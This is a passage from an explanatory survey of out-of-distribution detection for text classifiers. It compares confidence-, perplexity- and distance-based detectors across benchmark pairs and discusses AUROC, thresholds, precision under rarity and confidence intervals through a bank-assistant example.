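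*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that a trained classifier can reveal only whether an input produces uncertain predictions or unusual internal representations, not whether it came from the training distribution. According to the paper, some errors in detecting out-of-distribution inputs would therefore remain however good the classifier became.

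Real classifiers are not ideal and can learn background features. The derivation therefore predicts a tendency, which has to be tested on text.

### Confidence against perplexity on 14 pairs

Arora, Huang and He used text to compare two detectors of similar size. One used the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier with 110 million parameters, and the other used the perplexity of a GPT-2 language model with 117 million. They fine-tuned both models on the familiar data.

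Two of their 14 pairs have mainly semantic shift. In one, the familiar texts come from the five most frequent classes of a HuffPost news dataset, and the unfamiliar texts come from the other 36. In the second, the familiar texts are Wikipedia entries from four of DBpedia's 14 classes, and the unfamiliar texts are entries from the remaining ten. The other 12 pairs have mainly background shift. They are drawn from three review datasets (SST-2, IMDb and Yelp) and three inference datasets (SNLI, MNLI and RTE). Within each group, every dataset serves as the familiar one and is paired with each of the other two.

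The table shows eight of the 14 pairs. The last column belongs to a third detector, which they call an oracle.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Main shift | Confidence | Perplexity | "Oracle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news classes | Other news classes | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.720 |
| Four DBpedia classes | Other DBpedia classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 | 0.996 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | Background | 0.662 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
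| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| IMDb | Yelp | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 | 1.000 |
| Yelp | IMDb | Background | 0.618 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.756 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 | 0.967 |

Confidence was better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity was better on every background pair except MNLI with RTE (11 of 12). The results fit the derivation well, but only two pairs test the semantic half of the claim, and the result for one of them, DBpedia, depends on the measure. Confidence had a much higher AUROC there, but perplexity had the better FAR95.

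Two further experiments changed the amount of shift step by step. In one, Arora, Huang and He added Wikipedia text to the familiar film reviews and added online comments to the unfamiliar ones, in lengths from 25 to 200 words. Perplexity detected the difference better as the added text grew longer. In the other, they started with 40 familiar news classes and made ten more of them unfamiliar at each step. Confidence detected the difference better with each step. These experiments are stronger evidence than the dataset pairs because they kept most other things the same.

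The roles of the two datasets matter too. MNLI contains several genres, including fiction and articles from the magazine Slate. With fiction as the familiar text and Slate as the unfamiliar one, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.816. With the roles exchanged it reached only 0.606. A magazine covers many subjects, so a language model trained on it may find less to be surprised by in other genres. Across all 20 ordered pairs of five genres, confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.59, close to chance. (The classifier also remained accurate on most of these genres, so its steady confidence was often justified.)

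The contrast is weaker with larger models. When the researchers replaced both models with versions about three times as large, confidence became much better at separating IMDb from Yelp and almost matched perplexity, while the result on news classes hardly changed. They suspect that the larger classifier had learned some background features.

### An "oracle" that isn't an upper bound

The oracle was meant to estimate the best possible result. It is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar texts, an advantage no practical detector has. It used 80% of the test data for training and the other 20% for testing. On the news classes it scored 0.720, below the 0.789 of plain confidence, so it can't be an upper bound. It uses only which words a text contains, and short news texts on different subjects share many words. A stronger classifier trained on the same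 labels would presumably have done better.

The oracle is more useful as a measure of how easy a pair is. It scored at least 0.967 on all 12 background pairs, so word counts alone can tell the datasets apart. Any evaluator can train such a classifier in minutes. If it separates two datasets almost perfectly, a detector can get a high AUROC on that pair without responding to meaning.

### When repetition looks familiar

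Arora, Huang and He also tried eight challenge sets, built by hand or by program to expose weaknesses in models. For seven of them, the familiar data were the sentence pairs in MNLI.

| Challenge set | What it contains | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reviews | IMDb reviews edited minimally to reverse the verdict | 0.637 | 0.535 |
| HANS | Sentence pairs from templates, with many shared words but no inference | 0.550 | 0.983 |
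| Spelling errors | A misspelling in one word of the first sentence | 0.577 | 0.439 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 0.605 | 0.445 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that require reasoning about numbers | 0.758 | 0.275 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 0.516 | 0.196 |
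| Antonyms | The second sentence contradicts the first through an opposite word | 0.553 | 0.045 |

Perplexity ranked about 95% of the antonym pairs backwards because the second sentence in an antonym item repeats most of the first. When a recent phrase begins to appear again, a language model gives the rest of its words a high probability.

A text might consist of two ten-word sentences, with the model giving each word of the first a probability of 0.05. If the second sentence is new and equally hard to predict, the perplexity of the whole text is 20. If the second sentence copies the first but replaces one word, reversing the meaning, the model might give each of the nine copied words a probability of 0.9 and the replacement 0.01. The perplexity is then about 5.9, because the replacement has little effect on an average over 20 words.

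The added phrases fit this explanation. Adding "and true is true" once produced an AUROC of 0.424, and adding it five times in a row produced 0.196. Reversing the score would not help, because perplexity ranks the HANS pairs almost perfectly without reversal. Arora, Huang and He point out that someone could deliberately use repetition to get past such a detector. Repetition might also get past it unintentionally, for example when a customer pastes the same complaint three times.

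Confidence failed because many of these sets exploit shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words agree with each other. The classifier is still confident because the shortcut is present in the challenge items, but the shortcut no longer leads to the right answer.

### Near and far

Tests on near-OOD and far-OOD text can lead to opposite advice. Near-OOD text closely resembles the training data and usually comes from new classes in the same source, such as banking requests of a type absent from the training data. Far-OOD text usually comes from another field.

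Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, asked whether a detector needs a model trained on the familiar data. They used a pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, stored its embeddings of the familiar texts, and scored new texts by Mahalanobis distance or distance to the nearest neighbours. They then compared these scores with those from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table shows AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning.

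| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Score | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Inference pairs (RTE) | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Inference pairs (RTE) | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost news | Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost news | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.957 |
| Some HuffPost classes | Other HuffPost classes | Nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 0.925 |
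| Some HuffPost classes | Other HuffPost classes | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.877 |

With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, the pretrained model had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the seven unfamiliar datasets and about 0.99 on the seventh, IMDb. Fine-tuning made detection worse on all seven. When the unfamiliar classes came from the same news collection as the familiar ones, the pretrained model with Mahalanobis distance was barely above chance, and fine-tuning made detection much better.

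The reversal comes from how fine-tuning changes the embeddings. A pretrained model places texts from one source close together, whatever their class. Texts from another source form a separate cluster and are easy to detect, but texts of unlisted classes from the same source lie among the familiar ones. Fine-tuning separates the familiar texts into one cluster per class. This makes unlisted classes from the same source easier to detect, but texts from other sources can end up between the clusters, closer to familiar texts than before.

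Text length may also partly explain the perfect scores. In the versions of these datasets that Baran and colleagues used, HuffPost headlines average about ten words and newsgroup posts more than 200. A detector that only counted words would probably separate them well.

Language models detect far-OOD text better than near-OOD text, but the gap is smaller for larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. With distance-based scores and no fine-tuning, every size reached at least 0.99 on far-OOD text. On the near-OOD test, which used the banking requests in CLINC150 with half of the intents known, cosine distance reached 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest.

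Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score on the banking requests to 0.964, and its far-OOD scores stayed above 0.99. Liu and colleagues trained it to write the name of the class, which they found preserved detection better than adding a separate classification layer. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the loss on far-OOD text that Uppaal and colleagues observed.

A bank would worry about the remaining errors. When the known intents included requests like "what's my account balance" but not questions about bills, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classified most bill questions as balance requests, including "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these questions as unfamiliar, but it accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

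Difficulty also depends on what the system saw in training, so near-OOD text isn't always the harder kind. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compares the detector in IBM's platform for building virtual assistants with a classifier that treats "unsupported" as one more class. Both learned from examples of unsupported requests, nearly all from the same field as the supported ones.

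| System | Unsupported requests from the same field detected | Unsupported requests from other fields detected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for "unsupported" | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| IBM's detector | 80.8% | 71.4% |

The extra class worked well on the kinds of request it had been trained to reject but missed two-thirds of the others. IBM's detector lowers the classifier's confidence when a message is far from every stored example, so it depends less on having seen similar requests. The detector also made more mistakes on supported requests (88.0% correct against 90.4% in the same-field test), so part of its advantage may come from flagging more messages. Even so, which method did better depended on which of these two groups was tested.

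### Comparing several detectors

Baran and colleagues compared eight detectors on the same RoBERTa classifiers and trained each classifier five times. In their first series, the familiar texts were headlines from seven news classes. The table shows average AUROC for four of the detectors. ViM combines a text's embedding with its class scores.

| Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
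|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other classes | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Text in other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Scrambled words from the familiar headlines | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.607 |

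Nearest neighbours did best in every row, but its AUROC ranges from 0.676 to 0.998 depending on the unfamiliar text. That range is much wider than its 0.06 lead over plain confidence on other news classes. The result for scrambled headlines is the most worrying. A person would see at once that they are nonsense, but every detector scored them as fairly familiar because they contain the right words for their topic.

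The second series separated semantic from background shift, and the ranking of the detectors changed. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts on different subjects (computers, politics and sport), ViM was best on all six pairs, and energy beat confidence by 1 to 5 points. On six pairs of review datasets, energy was slightly worse than confidence on all six, and ViM and nearest neighbours were each best on three. Someone who tested only on newsgroups would therefore have recommended replacing confidence with energy, which would not have helped on reviews.

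Pairs with the same kind of shift can also differ in difficulty. Newsgroup posts about computers and posts about sport differ by semantic shift, and so do two groups of news headlines, but the nearest-neighbours method scored above 0.95 on every newsgroup pair and 0.80 on the headlines.

A new method can raise the average score while barely improving the hard cases. The averaged embeddings of Chen and colleagues brought a large improvement on unrelated datasets. They raised AUROC from 0.699 to 0.976 when the familiar text was SST-2 and the unfamiliar text was IMDb, but only from 0.834 to 0.838 on unlisted news classes.

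Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, improve on the probability of a text by using two versions of a language model, one before fine-tuning on the familiar data and one after. The anomaly score is the ratio

p(text, before fine-tuning) / p(text, after fine-tuning).

A long text has a low probability under both versions, so the ratio removes most of the effect of length, which can be very large. When the familiar data was 20 Newsgroups and the unfamiliar text was the much shorter SST-2 reviews, the plain probability from a Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

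The ratio works less well when the unfamiliar text is unlike ordinary language. On a collection of text messages, the plain probability separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 against 0.721. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ratio did worse on the text messages because the spam contains deliberate misspellings, to which the original model also assigns a low probability, so the ratio rises less. On the unsupported queries in CLINC150, the ratio reached 0.917, while an older method that uses the intent labels reached 0.982.

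No detector performs best everywhere in newer comparisons. *Text-ADBench* (2025) ran ten detectors on different embeddings of the same texts. On DBpedia, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.662 with one set of Llama 2 embeddings and 0.972 with embeddings from the same model after extra training for comparing sentences. If a paper gives its own detector better embeddings than its rivals, the detector's higher score may be due to the embeddings.

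*AP-OOD* (2026) reports a new detector that cuts the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation dataset, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation dataset. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested three detection methods on harmful text: energy, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance. Nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.84 on toxic comments. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules, all three had an FPR95 close to random guessing, while the paper's own method had an FPR95 between 1% and 5%. Toxic comments and jailbreaks often use ordinary words and concern ordinary subjects, so distance from familiar topics is a poor way to detect them.

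### What a set of test pairs must contain

Even an average over many pairs depends on the mix of shift types. Over the 14 pairs in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.85 and confidence 0.70, but 12 of those pairs have background shift. If 12 had semantic shift instead, and each detector's average for each type of shift stayed the same, perplexity would average 0.71 and confidence 0.81, reversing their ranking.

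A comparison that supports a general claim therefore needs at least these groups of unfamiliar text, with a separate result for each:

- **Unlisted classes from the same source**, in several random splits.
- **Listed classes from a new source**, with each dataset serving in turn as the familiar one. The report should also state whether the system ought to flag these texts at all.
- **Unrelated text** of about the same length as the familiar text, as a minimum that every detector should pass.
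- **Damaged or repetitive text**, such as scrambled words and repeated phrases, which can look more familiar than normal text.

Within each group, every detector should use the same trained model and, where it needs embeddings, the same embeddings. Scores from separate papers rarely meet this condition. For example, with SST-2 as the familiar text and IMDb as the unfamiliar one, the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier of the same size has an AUROC of 0.662 in one study and 0.832 in another, by Baran and colleagues. That gap is larger than the improvement reported for most new methods over old ones. Reporting the score of a simple word-count classifier for each pair would also help readers judge how difficult the detectors' task was.

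If one detector performs best in every group, it is reasonable to call it better. More often the best detector will vary by group, and the choice then depends on which texts the system is likely to receive. The bank's main problem is unlisted requests from its own customers, so it should give most weight to the first group. A detector that recognises newsgroup posts perfectly is of little use to the bank if it still lets questions about bills open the procedure for account balances.

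## What can a high AUROC hide?

Even if the bank tests its detector on the right kinds of unfamiliar message, it can't judge from AUROC alone whether the detector is fit for use. AUROC measures how well the scores rank random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar message, but the bank's staff will see only the messages flagged at one threshold, in traffic where unfamiliar messages may be rare.

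### When unfamiliar messages are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar messages at its threshold and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.96, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

Now 10,000 messages arrive, of which 1% are unfamiliar. The detector flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar messages and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of unfamiliar messages.

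| Share of messages that are unfamiliar | Unfamiliar messages caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. In general,

precision = share × recall / (share × recall + (1 − share) × false alarm rate),

where "share" is the share of messages that are unfamiliar. For half the flags to be correct when that share is 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with no loss of recall.

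Whether a precision of 14% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. It is 14 times the rate in the unsorted messages, and at half a minute per flag, staff could read all 575 in under five hours. But if each flag cuts off a customer's conversation, 495 needless interruptions may be too many.

A common response is to switch to the area under the precision-recall curve. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar graph data, makes the typical argument that AUROC can be over-optimistic when OOD inputs are rare and that the precision-recall area is better suited. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 publications that prefer the precision-recall area for this reason. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

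McDermott and colleagues also prove that the real difference between the two areas is which ranking mistakes they penalise most. The eight-message example used earlier to calculate AUROC illustrates this. With U for unfamiliar and F for familiar, the order from most to least suspicious was U, U, F, U, F, F, U, F. A familiar message is directly ahead of an unfamiliar one in two places, and a better detector might swap either pair.

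| Change to the ranking | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Swap the third and fourth messages | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Swap the sixth and seventh messages | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Both swaps improve AUROC equally, but the swap nearer the top of the list improves the precision-recall area more. This extra weight on the top suits a bank whose staff can read only the 100 most suspicious messages a day, but not one that mainly wants to avoid missing unfamiliar messages, because the ones it misses are further down. Which area is better for choosing a detector therefore depends on more than how rare unfamiliar messages are.

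Favoring the top of the list can also disadvantage some users. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with 5% positive cases and another with 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the area under the precision-recall curve helped mainly the first group, and in their more realistic simulation it worsened the ranking for the second. On real datasets, where the groups differed less, the effect was milder and sometimes absent.

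### One threshold for everything

Researchers calculate a separate AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset, but a working system must apply the same threshold to whatever arrives.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the difference this makes for two detectors of unfamiliar images: ODIN, which is based on confidence, and SNGP, whose scores take account of distance from the training data. Both used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each detector, they chose the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, then applied it to three unfamiliar datasets.

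| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN's average AUROC over the three datasets is 0.956, yet it classified half of the house numbers as familiar. With a threshold chosen for house numbers, it could have missed only 18.5% of them, but it would also have wrongly flagged 18.5% of familiar images. Choosing a threshold for each kind of unfamiliar input requires knowing in advance which kind is coming.

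Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold using a fourth unfamiliar dataset, CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test. ODIN's misses on house numbers fell to 17.0%, but its false alarms rose to 19.6%. They recommend setting the threshold either this way or from familiar data alone, and never from the datasets in the final test.

A detector's default threshold can be far from suitable. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images at their default threshold of 0.5. Three flagged fewer than 1% of real photographs, while another flagged 52 to 59%. The detectors' ranking by F1 at that threshold was very different from their ranking by AUROC (the rank correlation was 0.35 on the hardest images, where 1 would mean the same order). Part of this problem is easy to fix, because changing the threshold doesn't require a new detector. F1 was also a poor measure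 here, since the detector with the most false alarms ranked second.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) give a good example of the procedure for text in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. They tuned each detector on one set of texts, set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on a second set, made up of human texts, and tested it on a third. The Binoculars detector averaged 4.5% false alarms on the test texts, close to the target. It caught 92.0% of purely machine-written texts, but only 58.8% after the researchers replaced a fifth of each text with human passages at random positions.

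### Equal AUROCs, different scores

One detector might give every familiar message an anomaly score of 0.10 and every unfamiliar message 0.90. Another might give them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 1, but any threshold between 0.10 and 0.90 works for the first, while the second needs one between 0.49 and 0.51.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to capture this difference. It requires scores between 0 and 1. For every threshold in that range, they plot the share of familiar inputs flagged (the false positive rate) and the share of unfamiliar inputs missed (the false negative rate). AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves:

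AUTC = (area under false positive curve + area under false negative curve) / 2.

A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector that scores all familiar inputs 0 and all unfamiliar inputs 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

The two areas have a simple meaning. A familiar message with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to its group's total. The area under the first curve is therefore the average score of familiar messages. By the same reasoning, the second area is 1 minus the average score of unfamiliar messages, which gives

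AUTC = (1 + average familiar score − average unfamiliar score) / 2.

The two detectors above have AUTCs of 0.10 and 0.49. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC (0.264 against 0.336 for ODIN), although ODIN had the better AUROC.

Because AUTC depends only on the two averages, it can't replace AUROC. Suppose one detector scores all familiar messages 0.3 and all unfamiliar ones 0.7. A second scores every message either 0 or 1 and classifies 70% of each group correctly. Both have an AUTC of 0.30, but the first separates the groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.00, while the second's is 0.70.

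Humblot-Renaux and colleagues concede three drawbacks:

- AUTC rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score is meant to be an honest probability that the input is unfamiliar.
- It gives missed inputs and false alarms equal weight, although one may cost much more than the other. They suggest reporting the two areas separately or weighting them.
- It changes when someone rescales the scores, even if the order stays the same.

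The last drawback, that AUTC depends on the scale of the scores, is the most serious for comparing detectors. Stretching the second detector's scores of 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.10 and 0.90 would improve its AUTC from 0.49 to 0.10 without improving any decisions. Energy and Mahalanobis distance have no natural range from 0 to 1, so their AUTC depends on how a researcher rescales them. AUTC is more informative when the scale is fixed in advance. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, discusses it alongside AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a wider gap between scores makes detection more reliable on new data.

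### The part of the curve that matters

AUROC averages recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to a bank that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of familiar messages.

Two hypothetical detectors show how much this can matter. Detector A gives 60% of unfamiliar messages a higher anomaly score than any familiar message, but scores the other 40% like familiar ones. Detector B gives 60% of familiar messages a lower score than any unfamiliar message, but scores the other 40% like unfamiliar ones.

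| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| Partial AUROC up to 5% false alarms | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| False alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95) | 87.5% | 38.0% |

A is far better if the bank needs to keep false alarms low, but B is better if the bank must catch nearly every unfamiliar message. B's better FAR95 reflects this strength.

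Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false alarm rate, here 5%. Dividing the area by that rate gives the average recall over the range, which is at most 1. Chance level is then 0.025 instead of 0.5, so a detector with a partial AUROC of 0.30 can be useful.

In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl tested how well detectors selected by one measure perform on another. They used four common kinds of detector, with various settings, on data derived from 36 public datasets. Selecting by AUROC lost on average 2.4% of the best achievable recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, while selecting by partial AUROC up to a 5% false-alarm rate lost only 0.9%. When 5% of the training data consisted of anomalies, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%.

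They conclude that AUROC seems to be the worst of the popular measures for this purpose. The average harm was modest, though, since a 2.4% loss would lower a recall of 60% by about 1.4 percentage points. They made each selection on the test data to isolate the effect of the measure, so a real developer would face additional errors.

**Recall at 1% false alarms** is easier to explain to the people who will run the system. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed recall at a fixed false alarm rate, with confidence limits, for medical tests. Evaluators set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from a separate set of familiar messages, then measure the share of unfamiliar messages above it. Random guessing gives a recall of 1%. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) sets its threshold the same way to test whether an attacker could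 identify a model's training images.

The measure needs many familiar messages. With only 100, the one or two most suspicious set the threshold, so a single odd message can move it a long way. Checking the threshold also takes many familiar messages. If its true false alarm rate is 1%, a test with 100 of them will produce no false alarms 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The standard BANKING77 test with half the intents known has 1,560 familiar messages, so the number of false alarms would usually fall between 8 and 23, or 0.5 to 1.5%. With 10,000 messages, it would usually fall between about 80 and 120, or 0.8 to 1.2%.

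Stricter limits on the false-alarm rate need still larger tests. *WaveDetect* (2026), which detects machine-generated text, uses a limit of 0.1%, at which 1,000 human texts would produce only one false alarm on average. According to Škvára and colleagues, experts on antivirus software consider a rate of about 0.01% or lower tolerable. Škvára and colleagues also found that partial AUROC up to a 5% false-alarm rate was a good guide even for choosing detectors to run at 1%, probably because it averages over more of the data and is less noisy.

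Recall estimates are also imprecise when the test contains few unfamiliar messages. In the study *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, a test with 12 malignant cases gave a recall of 91.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

### How precise is the AUROC itself?

An AUROC from a small test could have come out quite differently with other messages from the same sources. Bootstrapping estimates this uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test data. Suppose the bank has anomaly scores for 50 unfamiliar and 50 familiar messages:

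1. Draw 50 scores at random from the unfamiliar group, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 50 from the familiar group in the same way.
3. Calculate AUROC for the 100 drawn scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times and sort the results.
5. Take roughly the 50th and the 1,950th as the ends of a 95% interval.

A formula by Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, predicts how wide the interval will be before anyone collects the data. With an AUROC of A, *m* unfamiliar and *n* familiar messages, the standard error is

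√([A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)).

Q₁ is the probability that two random unfamiliar messages both score higher than one random familiar message, and Q₂ is the probability that one random unfamiliar message scores higher than two random familiar ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A). The table shows the results for an AUROC of 0.90, with intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on each side.

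| Unfamiliar messages | Familiar messages | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.065 | 0.77 to above 1 |

With 100 messages in total, the interval is 0.13 wide, which is larger than most differences between published detectors. The last test has ten times as many messages as the first but is less precise, because only ten of its messages are unfamiliar.

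The impossible upper limit in the last row is a sign that symmetrical intervals work badly near 1. In simulations for *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014), three common kinds of 95% interval contained the true value only 88 to 90% of the time when AUROC was 0.9 and the test had 40 items. An interval calculated on the logarithm of the odds, A / (1 − A), where A is the AUROC, did much better. A bootstrap interval has zero width if a small test happens to give an AUROC of exactly 1, because every resample also gives 1.

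Resampling single messages also assumes that they are independent. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tested this assumption with simulated repeated measurements. When measurements from the same subject were very similar, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 63 to 82% of the time. A bank with several messages per customer should resample whole customers. In a held-out-class test, it should also consider resampling whole intents, because messages with the same intent are similar. For machine-generated text, Li and colleagues resampled each human text together with all the machine versions made from it.

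Comparing two detectors takes more data than many tests contain. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each detector needs 176 unfamiliar and 176 familiar items for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900. For AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.925, each needs 960 of each kind. These figures assume a separate test set for each detector. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains that if both detectors score the same items, the sampling errors in their AUROCs partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing the same items for both detectors each time and recording the difference between their AUROCs.

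None of these intervals covers the choice of unfamiliar dataset.

### Why keep AUROC, and what to report beside it

AUROC remains a sensible way to compare anomaly scores when nobody yet knows how they will be used. McDermott and colleagues argue that without knowing how serious different errors are, we have no reason to prioritize correcting one ranking mistake over another, and AUROC weights them all equally. Hanley and McNeil also want to separate a test's ability to discriminate from the mix of cases and the seriousness of errors.

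Other measures often agree with AUROC. In the experiments by Škvára and colleagues, the four kinds of detector had the same average order under AUROC as under most of the measures that concentrate on low false alarm rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, found that the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at 95% recall for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. A detector whose ROC curve is higher than another's everywhere is better at every threshold. The comparison is difficult when the curves cross, as they do for detectors A and B, so a report should include the curves.

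Beside each AUROC, a report should give the number of familiar and unfamiliar test items and a confidence interval. It should also give recall and the false alarm rate at one threshold, chosen without the test data and kept for every unfamiliar dataset. The threshold should suit the intended use, and where the acceptable false alarm rate is low but uncertain, partial AUROC is a useful addition. With an assumed share of unfamiliar inputs, readers can then work out the precision for themselves. (If the real aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend measuring the error rate on the inputs that the system accepts.)

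For the bank, such a result might be an AUROC of 0.90, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.92, based on 500 unlisted and 5,000 listed requests. At a threshold that flags 1% of listed requests, the detector catches 30% of unlisted ones, plus or minus four percentage points. If 1% of customers' messages are unlisted requests, about 23% of the flags will be correct. The other 70% of unlisted requests will still go to the wrong procedure.

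## Is unfamiliar text the same as text the model gets wrong?

The bank mainly wants to avoid wrong answers, but a detection test measures whether anomaly scores separate two groups of messages, regardless of how the assistant answers them. A detector with a high AUROC protects customers only to the extent that unfamiliar messages are also the ones the assistant gets wrong.

A message can be unfamiliar, because it comes from a new source or fits no listed intent. The classifier can be uncertain, meaning its confidence is low, and its answer can be wrong. The table shows how these properties can combine, using invented messages to an assistant trained on messages from the bank's app.

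| Message | Unfamiliar? | Uncertain? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top-up failed and now the card won't work", which fits two listed intents | No | Yes | No |
| "The card I reported lost has turned up", filed under "card lost" | No | No | Yes |
| A two-paragraph email about a lost card | Yes | No | No |
| "tsfr 200 to bank acc", filed under payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The cash machine swallowed my card", on no list, filed under "card lost" | Yes | No | Yes |
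| "Who won the match last night?", on no list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the football question has all three properties. A detector scores higher on a detection test if it flags the lost-card email and the misspelled transfer, although the assistant handles both correctly. Its score drops if it flags the message about the card that turned up, even though the assistant sends that message to the wrong procedure.

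### When good generalisation lowers AUROC

The same conflict appears in real data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier trained on the film reviews in SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Its confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.575, close to chance. That score makes confidence look like a poor detector of unfamiliar text, but there was little reason for confidence to be lower on Yelp, where the classifier made slightly fewer errors.

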